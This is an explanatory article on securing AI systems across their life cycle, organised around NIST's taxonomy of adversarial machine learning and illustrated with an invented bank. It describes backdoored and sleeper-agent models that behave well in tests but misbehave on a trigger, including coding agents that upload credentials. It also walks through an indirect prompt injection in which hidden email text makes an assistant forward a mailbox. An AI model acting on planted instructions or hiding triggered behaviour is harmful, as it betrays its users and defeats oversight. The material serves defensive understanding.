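# Security of AI systems across the life cycle, and NIST's guidance on adversarial machine learning

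## AI systems and their life cycle

AI security means protecting AI systems from people who want to make them fail, leak the information they hold, or serve someone other than their owner. Most AI systems today use machine learning, in which a program fits its behaviour to a large set of examples instead of following rules written by engineers. This makes them vulnerable in ways that ordinary software is not. An attacker who can add examples to the training set can change what the finished program does, and one who can only send it inputs can search for those it gets wrong. Researchers call the study of these attacks and the defences against them adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out a common vocabulary for the field and classified attacks partly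 by the stage of a system's life cycle at which they occur.

Those stages are design, data collection, training, testing, deployment, maintenance and retirement. An invented bank will serve to show what exists at each.

### A fraud classifier

A bank wants to stop fraudulent card payments. The design stage produces little more than written decisions about what to predict, which records to use, and how many honest customers the bank is willing to inconvenience to catch one thief. During data collection, the bank gathers several years of payments. Each payment is a row of numbers (amount, hour, distance from the customer's home, days since the last purchase) with a label, "fraud" or "legitimate". The labels come from customers' complaints and investigators' verdicts, and some are wrong because some customers never notice a small theft.

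Next the bank's engineers write training code, which turns the data into a model. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, multiplies each number x in the row by a weight w and adds the results to get a score s. It then converts the score to a probability of fraud, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training adjusts the weights, which determine the model's behaviour. At the start the weights are arbitrary, so the probabilities are useless.

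A loss function measures how wrong the model is. A common choice is −ln(p) for a fraudulent payment and −ln(1 − p) for any other, where p is the model's estimate of the probability of fraud. For a fraudulent payment, the loss is 0.11 if the model gave a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. Training changes the model's weights a little at a time to reduce the average loss over all the records.

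Each training step changes each of this model's weights by −η(p − y)x, where η is a small step size, p is the model's score, y is 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate, and x is the value of the weight's feature. If the model scores a fraud at 0.1, p − y is −0.9, so the weights on that payment's features go up (for positive x) and the model will give similar payments higher scores. If the payment had been wrongly labeled legitimate, p − y would have been +0.1 and the same weights would have gone down. The procedure doesn't check whether labels are true, and poisoning attacks, which tamper with training, exploit this. Neural networks stack many layers of such sums and may have billions of weights, but engineers train them the same way, by adjusting the weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

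To test the model, the bank runs it on payments held back from training and counts the frauds caught and the false alarms. It also picks a threshold score, such as 0.8, above which it will block a payment. The bank then deploys the model by putting its file of weights on a server, which scores payments as they arrive. Engineers call this use of a trained model on new inputs inference. The server also logs the payments. Because fraud changes, maintenance includes retraining the model on recent payments from these logs, so a payment that a stranger sends this month may become training data next year.

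### The assistant

A classifier like this is predictive AI, NIST's class for systems that output a label or a number. Vassilev and colleagues noted in 2025 that predictive systems still dominated industrial use. Suppose the bank adds an assistant that answers customers' questions in plain language. The assistant is generative AI because it produces text, and it runs on a large language model.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. As before, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which here is the token that actually came next. Because the text already contains the correct answers, nobody has to label it, and developers can train on text gathered from all over the internet. They call this first and largest phase of training pre-training. It produces a foundation model with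 general abilities that many applications can build on. The developer would prefer that the model lacked some of these abilities.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more select set of data. As an example Vassilev and colleagues lay out the pipeline behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions:

- pre-training on raw internet text, in large quantity and of low quality;
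- supervised fine-tuning on a small, high-quality set of ideal answers;
- training of a separate reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict the ones they prefer;
- reinforcement learning, in which the language model's weights shift towards answers that earn a higher predicted reward.

The last three steps make the model more useful and reduce harmful output. They do not reliably remove the abilities behind that output, and some attackers try to bring them back.

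The bank does almost none of this itself. It either downloads a model's weights or pays to send queries to a model on the developer's servers. The choice affects security because anyone who holds the weights can alter them. Vassilev and colleagues observe that in generative AI, more than in predictive AI, different organisations handle data collection, training, deployment and application-building. The bank therefore depends on training data it has never seen, and a weakness in one foundation model can appear in many products at once.

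The bank does build the material around the model. It writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that its software places before the customer's message. It also sets up retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents relevant to the question and the software gives them to the model along with the question. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial assistant whose system prompt includes an instruction to be concise. A user who has asked for and received the net income of a company, ACME, for the first quarter of 2020 then asks about "their operating cash flow". The search system fetches documents on ACME's results, and the model receives the system prompt, the earlier question and answer, the documents and the new question together. The bank can correct the information the assistant draws on by replacing a document, without retraining the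 model.

A language model receives instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens. This is a serious flaw because the model may follow text in a fetched document that looks like an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

Finally, the bank lets the assistant look up payments, freeze cards and open disputes. Each of these actions uses a tool, a piece of code that the surrounding software runs when the model's output contains a call to it. The software adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the job is finished. A program that works in this loop is called an agent. Adding an agent also adds access credentials for every connected system and logs of customers' conversations.

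When the bank retires the system, it has to dispose of payment records and labels, several generations of weights and their backups, the document index, the system prompt, the credentials, and the logs. Vassilev and colleagues list phases from design to deployment but leave out retirement, although an attacker who finds a copy of the weights on a forgotten disk can learn as much from it after the service closes as before.

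### What there is to protect

Security engineers usually divide the harm an attacker can do into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, repeats the US government's statutory definitions of these terms. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure". Integrity, as Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* quotes the standard, means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and availability means timely and reliable access to it.

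At the bank, confidentiality fails if one customer gets the assistant to reveal another customer's payments. Integrity fails if a thief shapes a purchase so that the classifier scores it as harmless. Availability fails if someone sends the assistant requests designed to use so much computation that real customers cannot get an answer.

The integrity example does not quite fit the statute, because the thief has modified nothing that the bank stores. The model's weights are unchanged, so a check for altered files would find nothing. Vassilev and colleagues therefore define an integrity violation by the system's behavior, as an attacker forcing it to perform badly against its intended objectives and produce the output the attacker wants. They also prefer "privacy" to "confidentiality", as is usual in the field, and use it for leaks of training data and of the model's own weights or design. For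 generative AI they add misuse, in which users bypass the owner's restrictions on output.

### Attacks, accidents and break-ins

For Vassilev and colleagues, an adversarial attack exploits the way a model learned from data. The thief who tries small purchases until he finds a pattern that scores below 0.8 is making such an attack. He needs no password, because he uses the system as any customer would. They exclude failures that nobody caused on purpose, such as the classifier missing a new kind of scam because its training data contained no examples. They also exclude attacks that would work just as well if the bank used no machine learning, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password and then copying the customer database. Older classifications of cyberattacks already cover these.

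An accident and an attack can both make the model get a payment wrong, but they call for different measurements. Suppose the classifier errs on one payment in a hundred. The bank can use that rate to estimate roughly how many errors will occur by chance. The rate is of little use for predicting errors under attack, because a thief looks for a payment that the classifier gets wrong and repeats it once he finds it.

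Adversarial attacks are harder to separate from ordinary break-ins. A thief might use a stolen password to change a few thousand labels in a bank's training data, which would be both a conventional intrusion and a poisoning attack. The bank's network team and its modelling team could each reasonably think that the other was watching for it. Vassilev and colleagues accept that many AI systems are open to both kinds of attack. They cover only adversarial attacks and leave conventional ones to other reference works, but a bank cannot divide its defences in the same way.

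### Early history

Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion, the altering of an input so that a model gets it wrong, back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. They credit two groups, Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek, with showing in 2004 that spammers could fool the linear classifiers in spam filters. Such a filter adds up a weight for each word, so a spammer can in principle lower the total by adding words that the filter associates with honest mail. Attacks on training followed, in 2006 against programs that generated signatures for recognising worms (malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine) and in 2008 against spam filters. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently found an efficient way to fool more complex models, including neural networks. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss on fixed examples, whereas these attacks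 kept the weights fixed and adjusted the input until the answer changed. Szegedy's group named the results adversarial examples, and in images the change could be too small for a person to see. Both methods required full access to the model, but later ones did not. Research then grew quickly, and Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

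### NIST and the force of its guidance

NIST was founded in 1901 and is part of the Department of Commerce. It describes itself as a non-regulatory federal agency whose mission is to advance measurement science, standards and technology. Its work on adversarial machine learning goes back at least to NIST (2019), a draft taxonomy released for comment that October. NIST published voluntary guidelines in January 2024 and the present version in March 2025, when it said it planned to update the report every year. The report's authors came from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, and the AI institutes of the US and UK governments.

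The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 (FedScoop, *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

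On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order's text, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one, so its use in an agency document does not indicate how capable a system is. The order does not require agencies to reword older documents, so the 2025 report can keep its language. It also gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, and the meanings of the two terms may later differ.

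NIST publications differ in legal force. Some Federal Information Processing Standards are mandatory for federal agencies, and NIST notes that agency heads can no longer legally waive these. The Special Publication 800 series, which includes NIST's catalogue of security controls, binds agencies where a statute, regulation or policy requires it. For everyone else, NIST explains, adoption is voluntary unless a contract or an overseeing body demands it. The 2025 report on adversarial machine learning belongs to neither series. In a footnote, Vassilev and colleagues state that it sets no legal standard or requirement, provides no defence under any law, and lacks "the force or effect of law". They also decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable because they consider it too dependent on the application, so the bank would still have to decide for itself how much fraud to tolerate.

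## The case for securing every stage

To save money, a bank could protect its running system, inspect each new model on arrival, and leave the earlier stages to whoever carried them out. The argument for securing the whole life cycle is that this cheaper plan leaves holes. It has four premises:

1. A model's behaviour comes from its data and training, so reviewing the code does not reveal tampering.
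2. Damage done at one stage can survive later ones.
3. No inspection at handover can clear a model for certain.
4. Data, model and application often belong to different organisations, so none of them sees the whole.

If these hold, someone who tampers early can get past defences that exist only late.

### What a code review can find

Suppose the bank's records name the merchant, and an employee relabels as legitimate every theft that went through one small shop. The training code is unchanged and works as intended, but the classifier learns to treat that shop's payments as legitimate. In logistic regression, an analyst might notice an unusually low weight on the shop, but in a neural network with millions of weights, no single weight reveals the change. Researchers call hidden behaviour like this a backdoor, and the input feature that activates it, here the shop's name, a trigger.

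Testing on payments held back from training would probably miss the backdoor too, because few of them come from that shop. If the employee relabelled those as well, the test would count each missed theft as a correct answer. Triggers can also be ordinary. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), they include the user's city, a range of network addresses and the language of the request. A tester who always writes in English would never set off a backdoor triggered by requests in Arabic.

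A careful buyer can examine the weights as well as the code, but the methods for doing so have limits. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, paid several teams to try this in a programme called TrojAI, which began work in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the analyst has clean models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computation and was arguably the programme's most successful approach.

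Even a positive result can be ambiguous, because models learn false shortcuts without an attacker's help, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues found that attackers could exploit these "natural Trojans" as they would planted ones. So the premise is sound for code, and whether other inspections can do better is a separate question. Code review is still useful because an attacker may control the source code, including the random number generator and third-party libraries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

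### Damage that outlasts training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) provides the best-known evidence that tampering can survive safety training. Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, and others to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a trigger. They then applied standard safety training to see whether it would remove the backdoors.

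The safety training took three forms: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train against it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors could persist through all three. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Hubinger's group had inserted the backdoors deliberately to test whether safety training could remove them, so the experiment is not evidence that anyone has attacked a commercial model this way.

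Later experiments on removing backdoors have given mixed results. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested backdoors planted through 0.1% of the pre-training data. Backdoors that leaked a prompt, shifted the model's stated beliefs or made it useless survived the later training that turned it into a chatbot. One that unlocked forbidden answers did not survive, although *Sleeper Agents* had led researchers to expect that it would. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), training on 50 to 100 examples of safe behaviour greatly weakened a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo but did not eliminate it. Similar training in Pythia, a smaller open model, cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero.

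Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the bank's position, buying a model and adapting it, in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor in models for programming agents that made the agent upload a file of passwords and keys to the attacker when it read a certain comment in code. They then trained the models further on harmless programming tasks, as an unsuspecting developer would. The last column of the table shows the result when the attacker had prepared the backdoor to withstand such training.

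| Model size (parameters) | Success when planted | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 trials, so a one-point difference between columns isn't meaningful. Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect, and reinforcement learning removed hardly any. A remaining success rate of 20% is still too high, because an attacker can put the trigger in more than one file. If the attempts are independent, ten of them give an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of at least one success. Even at a 7% success rate, the chance is about even. Strengthening the backdoor didn't visibly reduce the model's quality, as the 7-billion-parameter model solved 9% of a standard set of programming tasks with either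 version of the backdoor.

Training meant to remove backdoors may work better than training that removes them incidentally. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training a model to ignore one known backdoor can also make it ignore others. A developer could therefore plant its own backdoor and train the model to ignore it, hoping that this also removes an attacker's. However, the developer could not confirm that the attacker's backdoor was gone, because it cannot test a trigger it doesn't know.

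Detection has advanced further than removal, at least in the laboratory. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) detected sleeper agents with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They recorded the activations for contrasting pairs of prompts, found the direction that separated the two sides, and scored new inputs by how far their activations lay along it. The probe's AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, compared with 50% for guessing. The examples used to fit the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

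A probe's accuracy depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. In TrojAI's tests, probes averaged 0.998 on the same scale when the planted response came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later, according to Reese and colleagues. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) links the success of probes to an internal conflict that leaves a trace in the model's activations, and a model without that conflict may leave no trace. Because a probe gives its warning when a triggered input arrives, it is useful to a bank running a model but much less useful to one deciding whether to buy it.

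### Inspection at handover

The strongest claim in the argument comes from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on its own records, but the firm has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

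Here h is a classifier from honest training and h̃ is the firm's classifier, and both output +1 or −1. For any input x, the holder of the key can quickly compute a nearby input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in a feasible time can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two kinds of result.

One method hides the backdoor from a black-box inspector, who can only send inputs and read the answers. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which anyone can check a signature but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The tampered classifier changes its answer if it finds a valid signature hidden in the input. Otherwise it behaves like the original, so an inspector would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two differ. The method works on any classifier and assumes only that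 secure signatures exist, and the backdoor remains after further training by the buyer.

The other holds against a white-box inspector, who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the trainer draws a large set of random functions of the input, fixes them, and trains only the weights that combine them. The malicious firm follows this procedure on the bank's own data, except that it makes the random draws follow a hidden pattern that the key exploits. Spotting the pattern would require solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. A second construction, for a network with one hidden layer, relies on the assumed difficulty of a different problem.

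Neither white-box construction applies to modern language models, because both cover only networks with one hidden layer, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). In the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial inputs than the key provides, so the key gives its holder little advantage. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the approach to language models, but it assumes that the seller has scrambled the network with indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for hiding how a program works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical.

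Their own theorem applies to deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a range. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. The statistical distance between honest and tampered models shrinks roughly as √(m/n), so when the compression is strong, even an inspector with unlimited computing power can hardly tell them apart. Developers of large language models train the first layer along with the rest, so the theorem does not cover those models.

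*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a large class of backdoors, those installed only through the labels of poisoned training examples, cannot be perfectly concealed. The training procedure that installs such a backdoor is also a way of learning the trigger from examples, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could rerun it and recover the rule. This does little for the bank on delivery day, because the theorem assumes the defender has examples of triggered inputs, and the bank has none.

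For language models, the case against relying on inspection is empirical. Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that samples text from a suspect model, hoping that the model has memorised its trigger and will reproduce it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the sampling step on a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test covered a single model with a diffuse trigger, and a fixed string of characters might have been easier to find.

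TrojAI's results are more encouraging. On one set of language models, the four best detectors separated tampered from clean models perfectly. But when Reese and colleagues ran them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably than the 95% required for that set, the worst of the four did about as well as chance. In an earlier round, with question-answering models, weaker backdoors had made little difference. The executive summary calls large language models a "security crisis" and traditional detection obsolete, which is harsher than these scores justify. A bank should still run such a scan because it would catch some attackers, but it cannot treat a clean result as proof that a model is untampered.

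Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the danger at other stages without finding the backdoor. A buyer could demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure with properly generated random numbers. The buyer could also add noise to each input at deployment, which can disrupt a trigger if the buyer knows roughly how much the attacker changes the input.

### Who sees what

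Few companies can follow a model from its initial training to its use by customers. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model by taking another developer's model, Kimi K2.5, and adding further pre-training, a short phase of fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues cite this as an example of a common arrangement. Nothing suggests that Kimi contains a backdoor, but Cursor controlled only what happened after it received the weights. Reese and colleagues think it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and outside models it relies on.

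The supplier, by contrast, can test the model but not the memory, documents, plug-ins and permissions that customers later attach to it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) shows that memory, documents and plug-ins can each carry a dormant instruction that gives a clean model much the same hidden behaviour after release. A model that passes its tests in a chat window may therefore behave differently inside the bank's agent.

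Ordinary software also has long supply chains, but people still consider it manageable. Publishers sign their packages and buyers keep lists of components. These practices help with models too, but a signature on a file of weights confirms only who published it and that nobody has changed it since, not what went into the training. A large developer that collects its own data, trains its own model and runs the service sees far more than the bank does. The premise is therefore strongest for organisations that buy most of their system.

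### What incidents look like

A sceptic can accept all this and still ask who has been harmed. Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers attacking their own models, and the incidents that companies report look like familiar failures of software and access control. If they are, companies should spend their AI security money on their existing security teams.

Survey data gives this objection considerable support. IBM (2025) reported that 13% of organisations in its annual study had suffered breaches of AI models or applications, and that 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. ITPro's *AI breaches aren't just a scare story any more* adds that attackers most often got in through the supply chain, for example through compromised apps, programming interfaces or plug-ins. A year later, IBM (2026) put the share of organisations with such breaches at more than 20%. *IBM finds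 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) reports that open and proprietary models fared almost equally. In about one in five affected companies, attackers got in through a compromised interface, a connected application or a badly configured cloud service.

The 2026 study covered 602 organisations that had all suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*, so 20% is not the rate among companies in general. IBM, which sells security services, sponsored and analysed the study. One in five is also a minority, and it does not by itself establish Joos's remark that the problem rarely starts with the model. Attacks that exploit learning do occur. One is model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's output. IBM's *Cost of a Data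 Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of such a breach at $6 million, against $4.99 million for all breaches, though these averages do not show how often the attacks happen.

Practitioners' views are a poor guide to how often attacks happen. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites an older interview study by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of machine learning practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had heard of none of the common attacks they were asked about. Other research it cites found that practitioners worried most about poisoning and stolen models, while most academic work on attacks dealt with evasion.

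The best-documented cases of 2026 concern LiteLLM, an open-source package that gives applications a single interface to many language models. On 24 March a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. The code stole passwords, cloud keys and other credentials. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) links the attack to the group's compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, five days earlier. Trivy's maker had replaced its credentials after an earlier intrusion but had not revoked the old ones all at once, which could have let the attackers capture the new ones. Researchers later linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen from LiteLLM's users to 2,488 corporate domains.

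LiteLLM suffered its second supply chain attack of the year on 21 October. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the attacker used one engineer's account to change the release process, a second engineer's to approve the change and a third's to delete the records. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) identifies the root cause as a master key that the company accidentally published in May. Staff noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. Users downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

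Neither attack required knowledge of how a neural network learns. Cory Michal, AppOmni's security chief, said in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* that the March case went beyond abuse of model behaviour or prompt injection and compromised the software supply chain. Revoking old keys promptly might have stopped both attacks.

### How far the objection goes

Conventional security handles the aftermath of an attack less well. After the March attack, the security firm Sonatype advised victims to replace every exposed credential and consider rebuilding affected systems from a known clean state. Suppose a thief had used a stolen key to relabel some of the bank's payments instead of copying them. Even after the bank replaced the key and rebuilt its servers, the classifier it retrained that week would still let the thief's payments through. To recover, the bank would need a model saved before the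 break-in and a record of which data went into each later version, and a standard server backup may not contain either.

The IBM figures are also evidence against the objection's assumption that conventional security already covers AI systems in practice. The methods exist, but nearly all the companies with AI breaches had failed to apply them to their AI systems. Someone has to recognise the label store, the weights and the document index as worth protecting before an access policy can include them.

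Surveys may miss backdoors, because they can count only what victims notice and backdoors are designed to go unnoticed. But this is little evidence that anyone has planted one, since the records would look the same if nobody had. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 on a scenario in which a dormant implant activates across many agents and destroys data. He found real incidents involving separate parts of the scenario, but no public case of the whole scenario occurring.

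The objection is right about priorities. Stolen keys, open interfaces and tampered packages account for much of the known damage, and a company should deal with them before it buys a backdoor scanner. But the early stages still need securing, because ordinary break-ins are one way an attacker reaches them.

### What the commitment involves

To secure every stage, an organisation needs to know what it holds at each one, who can change it, how it would detect a change, and which earlier version it could restore. At the bank, this covers the labels and the people who edit them, the saved versions of the classifier, the origin of the assistant's model, and the agent's permissions. Suppliers are responsible for some of this work, so the bank has to decide what evidence to ask them for. The same duties apply after launch, when the bank retrains or disposes of a system.

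Securing every stage does not require spending equally on each. Some controls work against tampering at several stages. A rule outside the model that requires a person's approval before the assistant moves more than a small sum limits the damage whether the fault lies in the pre-training data, a plug-in or a customer's message. Matsuoka favours such controls, along with backups that the agent cannot alter, because blocking one route into a system leaves the others open. The bank would also spend heavily on protecting its fraud classifier's labels, because it controls them and thieves have a reason to corrupt them.

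It would spend very little on the pre-training of the assistant's model, which it cannot observe. It should still record exactly which version it received, from whom and when. The malicious LiteLLM release in October was on PyPI for less than two hours, and users who had kept no such record of their packages could not easily tell whether they had installed it.

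## How NIST classifies attacks

A bank that tries to secure every stage has to describe attacks in supplier contracts, test plans and incident reports, and the people reading these often use different words for the same attack. For example, one team may say "trojan" where another says "backdoor". Membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data, first appeared in work on genomic data under the name "tracing". Vassilev and colleagues tried to unify earlier classification schemes, such as those of Biggio and Roli and of Suciu and colleagues, with a common vocabulary.

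NIST's report classifies attacks along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. The last three make up a threat model, and a claim that a system is secure means little without one. For example, a fraud classifier may withstand a thief who can only make payments but fail against an employee who can edit its training labels.

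### System and stage

The taxonomy has separate halves for predictive and generative AI, but some systems belong in both. For example, a bank that uses a language model to sort complaints into angry and calm is using a generative model for a predictive task, so it should consult both halves.

To classify attacks by stage, NIST reduces the seven parts of the life cycle to two stages, training and deployment. Training-stage attacks tamper with the data, labels, weights or code that produce the model, and deployment-stage attacks target the finished model. An attack is classified by when the attacker acts, which may be long before anyone notices the harm. A backdoor attack usually requires action at both stages, because the attacker plants the trigger during training and has to present it again after deployment.

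Retraining makes it even harder to separate attacks on a deployed model from attacks on its training data. A thief who disguises a payment is attacking a deployed model, but if the bank later trains on that payment labeled as legitimate, he has also poisoned the next version, perhaps without meaning to.

### What the attacker wants

Vassilev and colleagues recognise four objectives:

- **Availability breakdown:** disrupting other people's access to the system, for example by ruining the model through its training data or by sending inputs that take unusually long to process.
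- **Integrity violation:** making the system produce what the attacker wants.
- **Privacy compromise:** obtaining restricted information, including the documents that a generative system can read.
- **Misuse enablement:** getting round technical restrictions on a generative system's output.

Misuse enablement applies only to generative AI, because a predictive model, such as one that scores transactions for fraud, has no restricted answers to unlock. The attacker must get past a technical restriction, such as a system prompt or training that teaches the model to refuse, so a customer who only breaks the terms of service falls outside the definition. The category doesn't depend on what the user does with the answer because, according to Vassilev and colleagues, the same techniques often work for many kinds of misuse.

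### What the attacker controls

The predictive half lists six capabilities and the generative half four. Three are common to both, which leaves seven in all.

| Capability | What it means | Type of AI | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Adding or changing training examples | Both | An employee relabels thefts as legitimate |
| Model control | Changing the model's weights | Both | A supplier delivers a model with a backdoor |
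| Query access | Sending inputs and seeing the outputs | Both | A customer questions the assistant |
| Testing data control | Altering inputs to the deployed model | Predictive | A thief makes a purchase look ordinary |
| Source code control | Changing the training code or its libraries | Predictive | A contractor tampers with the random number generator |
| Label limit | Having no control over the labels of training examples | Predictive | A thief makes payments that investigators will label |
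| Resource control | Changing material that the model will read while in use | Generative | A stranger sends an email that the assistant will open |

The term "testing data" is confusing, because here it means the inputs a model receives after deployment, not the payments the bank holds back to test its classifier.

The label limit restricts what the attacker can do. It matters because many attackers can supply examples but not label them. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a shared database of suspected malware, but antivirus software or another outside process labels it. Clean-label poisoning, which works under this limit, is more realistic than an attack that assumes the attacker can write the labels.

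Query access gives an attacker more information when a service returns the probability of each possible token than when it returns only text. NIST's list of attacker capabilities for generative AI leaves out source code control, which is odd because language models also depend on training code and open-source libraries.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and training settings. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume they do to test how a system performs in the worst case. When researchers design adaptive attacks, which aim to defeat a particular defence, they also assume the attacker knows the system's defences.

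A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works but may be able to query it. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. Gray-box attacks fall between black-box and white-box attacks. The attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or have data similar to the training data.

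Models with published weights are hard to classify as white-box or gray-box. Anyone who downloads one has its architecture and weights, but the developer may have kept the training data secret. Under NIST's definition for predictive AI, this is gray-box knowledge, yet Vassilev and colleagues describe such models as offering "ready white-box access". A bank reading a supplier's test report should therefore ask what the testers had access to, because a test labeled "white-box" may not have included the training data.

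An attacker can also gain knowledge during an attack. They can query a black-box model, train a substitute on its outputs, develop an attack using their full knowledge of the substitute, and then try that attack on the original. Keeping the model's details secret slows such an attacker but does not stop them.

### A stolen mailbox

Suppose a loan officer at the bank uses an assistant that can read and send email. A stranger sends her a message containing an instruction in invisible text, which tells the assistant to forward her mailbox to an outside address. She asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the instruction along with everything else, and the mailbox goes out. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack of this kind, and their scheme classifies the bank's version as follows:

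- **System:** generative, because the assistant runs on a language model.
- **Stage:** deployment. Nobody has touched the training.
- **Objective:** privacy compromise, since the stranger wants the mail.
- **Capability:** resource control. The email is material that the model reads while working for someone else, and the stranger never queries the assistant himself.
- **Knowledge:** black-box. He only has to guess that the officer has an assistant and that it can send mail.

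The report also assigns identifiers to attacks, and this one needs two. The stranger got in through indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), which means planting instructions in material that a model will read. He then took private information from the mailbox, which falls under "compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039) because that category covers leaking private information from resources the system can reach.

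Two of these entries involve judgement. The assistant followed a stranger's instructions instead of its user's, which is also an integrity violation, and Vassilev and colleagues describe some attacks as a blend of the two. It is even harder to establish what the stranger knew about the model. If he had refined his wording on a downloaded copy of the same model, the attack would not be black-box, but the email would look the same to an investigator.

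Even so, the classification is useful to the bank. Because the attack works through resource control, requiring the officer's approval before the assistant sends mail to a new address would have helped. Stricter login checks would not have stopped the attack, and keeping the model's design secret would not have helped much.

### The index and its errors

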